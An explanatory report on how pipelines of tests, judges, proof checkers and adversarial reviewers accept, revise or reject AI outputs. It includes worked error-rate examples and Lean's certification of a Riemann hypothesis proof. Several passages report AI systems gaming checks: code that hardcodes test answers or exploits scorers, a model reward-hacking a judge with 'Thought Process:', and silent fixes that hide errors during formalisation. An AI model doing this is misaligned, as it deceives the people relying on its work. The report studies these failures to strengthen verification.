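# Accepting, revising or rejecting AI outputs: how multi-stage verification works

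## What a verification pipeline decides and how its errors are counted

A verification pipeline is a series of checks that an AI model's output, such as an answer, a proof, a piece of code or a report, goes through before it is used. Each check, or stage, returns a verdict, and the pipeline uses the verdicts to decide whether to accept the output, send it back for revision or reject it. Developers build these pipelines because language models produce incorrect work that looks correct, and produce it faster than people can review it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company by October 2025.

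Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February and a model writes a patch. The first verification stage runs the program's test suite on the patched code. In the second, another model tries to find a date on which the patch fails. In the third, a judge (a model or person who gives a verdict against stated criteria) reads the patch and decides whether it fixes the reported fault without changing anything else.

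The pipeline accepts the patch if the tests pass, the reviewer finds no bad date and the judge approves it. Suppose instead the reviewer finds that the patched program accepts 29 February 2100, a date that does not exist, because its code treats every fourth year as a leap year. The approach is sound and the fault is local, so the pipeline returns the patch for revision with the bad date attached. Now suppose the patch stops the crash by suppressing the error and returning today's date. The tests pass because they don't check the returned date, but the judge finds that the patch hides the fault. The pipeline rejects this patch because nothing in it is worth fixing.

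A pass or fail verdict doesn't show whether a failed output should be revised or rejected. That choice requires a reason for the failure and some estimate of how serious it is. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia builds the choice into its verifier. Aletheia outputs a correct solution, sends one that needs minor fixes to a reviser, and has the generator start again if the solution is critically flawed. It can also report that it failed to solve the problem, which saves users from reading a bad proof. Revision is risky because it can break a correct output.

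### What each kind of check can establish

The test suite in the example is a grounded check, meaning that it compares the output with something outside the model, such as a test, a proof checker, a source document or a record. Its verdict is only as reliable as that comparison and covers nothing beyond it. Passing tests show that the program behaves as expected on the tested inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. An attacker who made repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Formal proof has a similar but narrower gap. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.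 *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about computation in general, noting that running a program removes arithmetic slips but doesn't show whether the program encodes the right question.

In adversarial review, the second stage, a model or person tries to show that the output is wrong. A date that anyone can enter to reproduce a failure proves the patch wrong. An objection without such a demonstration may itself be false. A review that finds no fault does not prove the output correct, and its weight as evidence depends on how often the same reviewer finds faults that exist. Trębacz and colleagues think the search often takes little effort, because refuting a code change takes a few well-aimed hypotheses, while writing one takes broad exploration. They also warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

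Judges can assess questions that have no test, such as whether a report answers what its reader asked, whether the evidence bears on the claim, and whether an explanation is clear. However, the verdict depends on the judge's own ability and biases, with no external check to correct it.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review system for research that assigns each question to the stage that can settle it with the least effort. Software first checks in seconds that every claim in a submission links to an experiment and every reference resolves. A model then scores the argument from 1 to 5 on six dimensions without running anything. It checks, for instance, whether a causal claim has an experiment that isolates the cause. Authors can revise after this stage. Next, an agent re-runs the central experiments at small scale, without seeing the reported numbers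 so that it cannot copy them, and checks whether the results point in the claimed direction. Claims that would take too many resources to re-run are marked unverified rather than failed. Human reviewers judge what remains, mainly significance and novelty.

### Two error rates

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails. Either rate is nearly useless on its own, because a trivial check can make it zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 such programs, between 68 and 75, depending on the set-up, rejected every case. Their false acceptance rate was therefore zero, but they produced over 93% of the batch's false rejections.

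Real checks differ widely in how often they pass wrong answers and how often they fail correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based answer checker that passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones. Checkers of this type fail correct answers mostly because of notation. A language model judging the same benchmark passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, had the opposite tendency in a test with artificially corrupted answers, passing 2.0% of wrong answers and failing 39.2% of correct ones.

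Papers name these rates differently, and "false positive" can be misleading because it has two opposite meanings. Most work on verifiers calls acceptance the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong output that was accepted. Work on detecting errors often calls flagging an output the positive result, so a false positive is a correct output that was flagged. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, uses the second meaning, so its false positive rate is what this report calls a false rejection rate.

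Both rates also depend on a standard of correctness, which people may not agree on. If a proof must have valid steps as well as a right answer, then a proof that reaches the right answer through a blunder counts as wrong, and the error rates of every check change. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of their tools depended on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a fabrication. The rates also depend on how undecided cases are counted. One of Kim and colleagues' tools, which they developed alongside the benchmark, leaves about 14% of references undecided. It catches 82% of the fabricated references if the undecided ones are counted as valid, and 99% if they are left out.

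### Why a check has no reliability of its own

Someone about to use an accepted output wants to know the precision of acceptance, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. This precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that were correct before any check.

Suppose a check passes 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 570 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, so its precision is 570 out of 650, or 87.7%. If its error rates stay the same on 1,000 outputs from a harder set of tasks, of which only 200 are correct, it accepts 190 correct outputs and 160 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 54.3%.

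| Correct among 1,000 | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Precision of acceptance | Rejected, correct | Rejected, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 570 | 80 | 87.7% | 30 | 320 |
| 200 | 190 | 160 | 54.3% | 10 | 640 |

In general, with base rate *b*, false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *r*:

precision = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*a*]

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same ratio as the upper limit on what a system can achieve by drawing more candidates and submitting one that its verifier accepts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) describes a check by the ratio of its true acceptance rate to its false acceptance rate, which for Check A is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by that factor, whatever the starting odds. In a batch with 600 correct outputs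 and 400 incorrect ones, the odds become about 7 to 1. In a batch with 200 correct and 800 incorrect, they become about 1.2 to 1.

So a check can be useful even when its precision is low. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a verifier's contribution as its precision minus the accuracy of the model that produced the answers. By that measure, Check A adds 27.7 percentage points in the first batch and 34.3 in the second, even though its precision is far lower in the second.

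Rejections become less reliable as more of the outputs are correct. Check A's rejections are right 98% of the time in the batch with 200 correct outputs, but 91% of the time in the batch with 600. When nearly everything is correct, most rejections are wrong, and this is the usual situation for reference checkers. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references. Among the tools that they neither designed themselves nor gave database access, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most precise flags at that rate. It flags 47.6% of fabricated references and 5.0% of valid ones. In 10,000 references with 200 fabrications, it would flag about 95 fabrications and 490 valid references, so about one flag in six would be right. Its precision of acceptance would be almost 99%, but accepting every reference unchecked would give 98%.

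In practice, a checker's error rates change along with the base rate, although the analysis so far has held them fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so their wrong answers look like solutions, while weak models contradict themselves. Checkers also rejected more correct answers on hard problems, in part because they worked out their own answer, got it wrong, and marked down the solution that disagreed.

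A better generator's advantage can therefore shrink after checking. Suppose, with invented solve rates, that one model is right 60% of the time and another 80%, and that a check passes 95% of correct answers from both. Suppose also that it accepts 32% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger model's, the rates that follow from Zhou and colleagues' figures. The precision of acceptance is then 81.7% for the weaker model and 82.1% for the stronger, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 0.4 points. In the same study, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between a smaller and a larger Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5 on one band of fairly easy problems.

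A check's error rate is measured on particular outputs from a particular generator doing particular tasks. It may hold in another setting, but somebody has to show that it does.

### What it means for two checks to err independently

Most pipelines have several stages, and the value of the second depends on whether it catches the wrong outputs that the first let through. The simplest assumption is that the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an output is correct, one check's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. The chance that both checks pass a wrong output is then the product of their false acceptance rates, and the chance that both pass a correct output is the product of their rates of passing correct outputs. In the first batch, Check A passed 80 of the 400 wrong outputs. A second check that errs independently of Check A would pass the same share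 of those 80 as of all 400.

The condition "once it is settled whether the output is correct" matters because two good checks agree most of the time just by responding to correctness, and that agreement is harmless. If they agree on the wrong outputs more often than the multiplication predicts, their errors are correlated. A common cause, according to Han, is that a verifier from the same model family as the generator, or with similar training, tends to miss the mistakes the generator often makes. Assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic, but a pipeline's designers should test that assumption.

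### Releasing outputs, filtering data and scoring models

People use the same checks for three jobs, and an error costs something different in each.

Scoring measures how often a model is right, without having to identify which answers are wrong. Known error rates therefore do little harm, because one can subtract their effect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) relates the pass rate a judge reports to the true accuracy. Solving that relation for accuracy gives (pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*). Check A passes 65% of the first batch, so the formula gives an accuracy of (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 60%. It passes 35% of the second batch, for which the formula gives 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, using error rates estimated from a set of answers whose correctness is known.

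The weak point is reusing those estimates for a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) observes that this assumes the judge behaves the same way towards every model, and Zhou and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that assumption. If a model is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and Check A passes 40% of them instead of 20%, the corrected score comes out at 85%.

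Filtering data or rewarding a model during training requires many examples, but losing some is acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive check for training because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. An error in the check is more serious if the model being trained can learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve answers that began like a piece of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

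Neither remedy is available when outputs are released one at a time, which is the main case here. No formula can identify which 80 of the 650 outputs accepted by Check A are wrong, and each output goes to somebody who will rely on it. Cai and colleagues treat the decision as choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, given what the checks have revealed so far. In the first batch, about seven accepted outputs are correct for each wrong one, so releasing them all is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong release is less than about seven times the benefit of a correct one. In the second batch, the limit is about 1.2 times.

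Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their deployed reviewer miss some faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. This trade-off suits a reviewer whose comments go to a person who makes the final decision. If accepted outputs went straight into use without a person checking them, the same setting would let more faulty work through.

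## Checks against tests, proofs and sources

A grounded check compares the output with a specification, such as the expected results in a test suite, the text of a cited source, or a theorem stated in a formal language. It may fail because the comparison goes wrong or because the specification leaves out part of what the user wanted. Computers run tests and check formal proofs very reliably, so when those checks fail, the cause is usually the specification. Comparing a sentence with its source is harder, so errors in the comparison are often a problem too.

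### What a passing test suite shows

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The calendar patch treats every fourth year as a leap year. In fact, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 2100 will not be. The patch is therefore correct for every year from 1901 to 2099. The faulty patch would pass a separate test for each of those 199 years.

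Developers often measure a test suite by its coverage, which is the share of the program's lines or branches that run during the tests. One test for 2023 and one for 2024 give the faulty rule 100% coverage, because together they run every line and produce both outcomes. Coverage can't reveal the fault, though, because it measures only existing code and nobody wrote the exception for century years.

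Coverage helps more when the fault is in a line that has never run. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) checked model-written code for invented packages, imports and functions in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of 950 conversations on law, research, medicine and programming. Depending on the model, they found at least one in 15.8% to 74.6% of the programming answers. A Python program that calls a non-existent function usually runs normally until it reaches the call, so a test suite that never reaches the call will miss the error.

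Adding tests helps, but only slowly if the inputs are random. If a fault affects a share *q* of inputs, *n* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one input in a thousand, a hundred tests miss it 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that down to 5%. Good testers choose inputs where faults are likely, such as century years, but they can only choose cases they think of.

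In the SWE-bench Verified experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a persistent attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks. This gives some idea of how much room real test suites leave for wrong patches, but it isn't the false acceptance rate for ordinary patches. That rate depends on how often a model writes such a patch without trying to, and on how many attempts it gets.

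*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers written by AI research systems and found solution code that exploited the scoring program instead of solving the task. Code can do this by hardcoding the answers to known test cases, or by working backwards from how the scorer awards points. Hidden tests make hardcoding much harder. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used them to score its system's solutions to the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. But hidden tests still miss any case the test writer forgot. To catch exploits, *ScientistOne* has models read the solution code alongside the scorer and the task description, then takes a majority vote, so the check relies on the models' judgment as well as on the tests.

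Test suites also fail correct code. A test that compares the exact wording of an error message will fail a patch that words it differently, even if the user only asked for the crash to stop.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Reports have no test suite, but they usually cite sources that a checker can look up. The standard method goes back to the systems FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). It splits a text into single claims, because a sentence can be partly true, then searches for evidence on each claim and decides whether the evidence supports it.

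In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited a real paper and gave its details correctly. However, SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time, so the claim about time-sensitive knowledge is false. A checker that only looks up the reference would miss the error.

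The pipeline that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026 tests the reference and the content separately. A model first extracts each claim with its reference. A second model call then writes a search query, gets five results, and decides whether it has enough evidence or needs another query, up to a limit of five rounds. In each round, the pipeline typically downloads up to two web pages and one PDF in full. It cuts the texts into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.

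A judge model then decides whether the reference is real and correct, and whether the text supports the claim. The claim fails if either answer is no. If the judge can't decide, the pipeline passes the claim to a model that can search the web. The pipeline flags technical failures separately, so a broken download doesn't count against the claim.

Reading the full text is the main change from SAFE, which uses only the snippets that a search engine returns. A true claim can fail if its support is in a table or footnote that the snippet omits, and an ambiguous snippet can let a false claim pass.

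Testing content separately matters a great deal. The table shows Fan and colleagues' results on research questions for two models from late 2025. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming a checker that looks up references perfectly but never reads them.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Claim fails overall | Failed claims that a reference-only check would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
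| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 76% |

Web search makes both models more accurate, but it makes a reference-only check less useful because the models now cite real papers, and most of the remaining errors are about what those papers contain. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

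To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours annotating more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The pipeline matched their consensus on whether the reference was correct for 97.0% of claims. It matched their consensus on whether the content had support for 87.9%, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%.

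These figures are encouraging, but the sample is small. The pipeline leads the OpenAI model on content by only about four claims, so another sample could easily reverse their order, though the pipeline costs only about a third as much. An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. If half the claims were unsupported, 12% disagreement would mean that the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero to 24%.

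Errors in the early steps matter as much as errors in the verdict. A claim that the extractor misses is never checked, so if it misses 10% of false claims, at least 10% of false claims will be accepted, however good the judge is. Fan and colleagues extract only claims that come with a reference. This works for a benchmark that tells models to cite everything, but in a release pipeline an uncited falsehood would get through. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on extraction, retrieval and verdict together, and found marked differences between a model's accuracy on verdicts alone and its performance across all three steps.

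And even a perfect source check only establishes that the source supports the claim. If the source is wrong, the claim passes anyway.

### Matching each claim to its own kind of evidence

Some claims have no published source to check. When a research paper reports the score of a new experiment, the evidence is in the experiment's own records. Meng and colleagues designed ScientistOne, a system that writes research papers, with this in mind. Every claim in its papers must trace back to a suitable type of evidence. They also wrote an audit that anyone can apply to a finished paper if its code and bibliography are available.

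| Claim | Evidence it must trace to | How the audit checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation ("Smith et al. showed X") | A real publication whose content fits the description | Looks up each reference in scholarly databases |
| Number ("achieves 87.3%") | A recorded output, such as an experiment log | Re-runs the submitted code and compares the main score |
| Method ("we use a 3-layer network") | The code that implements it | Models compare the method section with the code and vote |
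| Conclusion ("beats the baseline by 5%") | Other supported claims, joined by valid reasoning | No separate check |

The audit covered 15 papers from each of five AI research systems, including ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues built. The worst of the other four invented 21% of its references. Among those four, scores passed the re-run in as few as 42% of a system's papers, and method descriptions matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers, depending on the system. Meng and colleagues found no invented references among ScientistOne's 337. Its scores passed the re-run in all 12 cases, and its method descriptions matched the code in 14 of 15 papers.

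ScientistOne has an advantage in this audit because the same team designed both. The audit's reference check establishes only that a cited publication exists. In Fan and colleagues' results, nonexistent publications were the smaller part of the problem once models could search the web. ScientistOne also checks what its citations say before it releases a paper, but only against abstracts. Both checks could therefore miss a false claim about a detail that isn't in the cited paper's abstract.

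### How the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics allows a stricter check. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. No referee could read that much, so mathematicians had to rely on the formal check.

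A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The statement applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post on how to interpret such claims.

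**The statement is right.** The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces Mathlib's version, which says that if zeta is 0 at *s*, and *s* is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even numbers are known zeros, which the hypothesis excludes. The number 1 is excluded because zeta is undefined there, but Lean has to assign it a value.

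The evidence for this criterion is the judgment of experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the definition. If they had missed an error in it, the 17 million lines would have proved a different theorem. Buzzard shows how easily this happens with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. It compiles, but it is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do no lasting harm, since nobody could prove the false statement, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

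**The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled the library with Lean's own tools and got the same exported proof file. If it had failed to compile, there would have been no proof to assess, but the hypothesis would have been no less likely to be true. The computer might also have caused the failure. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

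However, a Lean file can compile without proving its result, because the keyword "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, or the author can assume the result as an extra axiom.

**The code proves that statement.** In a library of this size, a familiar name could refer to an altered definition. The community therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains just the statement. Two independent tools, comparator and the compare mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. According to Zhang and colleagues, who use comparator in their own system, it builds the submission in an isolated environment, matches the theorem against the trusted statement, allows only approved axioms, and sends the exported proof to the kernel.

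Sutherland also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. A failure here would have meant that the proof was a valid proof of something else, or that it assumed what it should have shown.

**The proof is valid under several checkers.** In 2026, people found bugs in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend running several checkers in the hope that they don't share the same bug. The community ran Lean's own kernel, con-leche, a related checker called con-ron, and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages. They used an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could interfere with the check. If a sound checker had rejected the proof, that would have meant the kernel had accepted an invalid step, and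 the hypothesis would have remained unproved.

Con-leche, which Breitner created with Claude, comes with a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, and the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same fault.

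A pipeline that treated "declined" or "timed out" as "wrong" would have rejected the correct proof that Sutherland checked. According to Sutherland's log, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they could not handle one type of definition in it. A newer con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

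In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the compilation, the search for axioms and the kernel check at the University of Waterloo, and added a check with a second kernel. All of these finished without errors on 21 November. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, which was 265 pages long by 22 November, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims but proves none of them outright.

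### A written proof and a formal one

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil wrote in his *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad had been examining the proof closely for months and that it looked good so far. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. IANS (2026), a news agency, reported Vakil's view that mathematicians could not accept the proof until someone resolved the problems.

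Within about a day, the unreadable Lean proof had a certificate, while Masullo's written proof had drawn a list of objections. These may not be fatal. Somebody has to work out whether each one is right and, if it is, whether Masullo can repair the step. Lean avoids such disputes once people agree on the statement to be proved, because every step either passes or fails. But a written proof can explain why a theorem is true, which is hard to learn from 17 million lines of code.

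A Lean proof can be valid even when the written proof it accompanies is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model corrected the factors without flagging the change and returned a valid proof, which did not reveal the error in the written one.

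Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They say the paper's own argument still needs a referee, though they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong. They also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result concerns the worst case, and a reader can still compare a particular lemma with its translation, as they did.

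### Whether the specification states the claim

No check against tests, proofs or sources can establish by itself that its specification states the intended claim. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns of this problem for formal statements.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the published proofs of three AI theorem provers. They distinguish misaligned statements, which differ in meaning from the original problem, from vacuous ones, whose assumptions can never be met. For example, a theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd is vacuous. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is true, and a prover can get credit for showing nothing.

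All 635 proofs from two of the provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, passed the audit of the kernel's verdicts and axioms. Eleven also relied on Lean's compiler being correct, which a stricter version of the audit does not allow. But on DeepSeek's proofs of competition problems from the miniF2F test set, an automatic measure of alignment rated 15.2% of the statements as misaligned. If that is right, at most about 85% of those proofs establish the theorem a reader would assume, even though all are formally valid.

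The 15.2% comes from a program that measures how similar two texts are, so it could be wrong about individual statements. Yang and colleagues report that the figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert annotation. That supports the overall figure but doesn't show that the program and the experts picked out the same statements. For the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, the released "proofs" are just the problem statements with "sorry" in place of each proof.

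The gap is larger when models write the statements for research-level mathematics. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their system translate 143 problems in theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only about 57% to 62% kept the original meaning. Compilation was therefore almost useless as a check on meaning, because nearly all the unfaithful translations compiled too.

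Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but isn't the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard notes in the Xena post that in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper instead. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did.

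A formal check is most useful when the statement is much easier to examine than the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was close to ideal because its statement takes a couple of lines and rests on definitions that experts had already examined. The statements in Buzzard's other examples are harder to examine. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that the proof went through. A random mistake would probably have made the theorem false and unprovable, but the proof doesn't rule out a mistake that left the theorem provable.

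Two of the systems described above deal with this by reviewing the statement before anyone tries to prove it. In Chen and colleagues' system, an agent compares the original text with the Lean statement and the full text of any new definitions. Zhang and colleagues' system for physics problems also has a reviewer, which rejects statements that leave out a physical law, are true by definition or assume the answer. Both systems then freeze the statement so that the prover can't make its task easier by changing it. The reviewers are language models and can misread a statement. A misreading produces a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and no later run of the kernel will detect the error.

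## Reviewers instructed to refute the output

An adversarial reviewer looks for cases that a test suite misses, such as the year 2100 for the calendar patch. The reviewer must return something that others can check, such as a date that breaks the patch, a failing test, or the exact step where a proof goes wrong. The patch passes this review only if none of the reviewer's objections proves correct.

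A reviewer who only has to evaluate a patch can call it faulty without identifying an input that makes it fail, and can be right by luck. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, measured the gap between judging whether a program is faulty and demonstrating the fault. They gave models programs written for programming contests and asked whether each one was correct. If a model said no, it also had to write a script that produces an input on which the program fails. A separate judging system then checked that the input was legal and that the program failed on it.

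One set contained 1,046 faulty programs that had passed the standard tests before another user broke them. Working without tools, Qwen3.6-35B called 88% of them faulty but broke only 11%. Claude Opus 4.8 called 76% faulty and broke 67%. Qwen is the weaker reviewer but looks better if only verdicts are counted, because the set contains no correct programs that it could wrongly call faulty.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware code, shows the same gap in written explanations. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty modules as faulty but identified the actual fault in only 41%. This is mainly a weakness of poor reviewers, since the models as a group identified the actual fault in 94% of their correct detections.

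Training on verdicts can make a reviewer stop looking for evidence. In Deng and colleagues' training set, 85% of the programs were wrong, so a model could earn most of the reward by always guessing "wrong". When they rewarded only the verdict, average tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to less than one. They then cut the reward for correctly judging a program wrong to 0.05 out of 1 and gave 0.75 for an input that broke the program. With tools and this training, Qwen3.6-35B's overall success rate at breaking faulty programs rose from 16% to 63%.

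The reviewer still fails to break 37% of faulty programs. If it never breaks a correct program, surviving its attack multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 2.7 (1 / 0.37). This is useful evidence, but much weaker than a working counterexample.

### Refute-or-Promote

Software maintainers now receive many AI-written reports of defects that don't exist. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug bounty programme after such reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a pipeline for filtering out false reports before anyone sends them. In a 31-day campaign on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, some AI agents proposed defects and others tried to rule them out in four stages.

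In Stage A, an advocate agent argues that the candidate is a real defect, while two attackers argue that it isn't. The attackers see the claim but not the advocate's argument, so that the argument can't sway them. The candidate survives if neither attacker finds a refutation in the code and the advocate makes a plausible case.

Stage B has two advocates and three attackers. One attacker sees the full analysis, one sees only the claim, and the third, which uses a stronger model, sees a selective summary. In Stage C, agents test the candidate on the actual software. Attackers also review its severity score, which they lowered in eight of nine cases. In Stage D, a critic from a different model family gets a short summary and makes its own assessment, because models from the same family often make the same mistakes.

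The pipeline rejected about 135 of about 171 candidate security defects, or 79%. That figure combines results from different versions of the protocol, which changed during the campaign. In two libraries that Agarwal reviewed under the settled version, the pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. With a sample this small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%.

Agarwal estimates that Stage A rejected about 63% of candidates and Stage B about 42% of the rest. Those two rates would reduce 171 candidates to about 37, which leaves almost nothing for the later stages to reject. Yet Agarwal attributes about five rejections to the critic from the other model family. The totals don't add up because some campaigns ran several waves of candidates, and Agarwal assigned rejections to stages only afterwards.

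A high rejection rate shows that the pipeline is strict, but not that it is accurate. Better evidence of accuracy comes from outside the pipeline. Four of the surviving defects received CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for security flaws, and maintainers merged eight other security-related fixes. Nobody knows how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real defects.

A defect report is also harder to refute than a patch. An attacker can refute the claim that a patch is correct with one bad date. To refute the claim that a program has a flaw, the attacker has to show that no input can trigger the flaw, or that the program doesn't behave as the report describes. Two of the campaign's failures show how agents can get this wrong in either direction.

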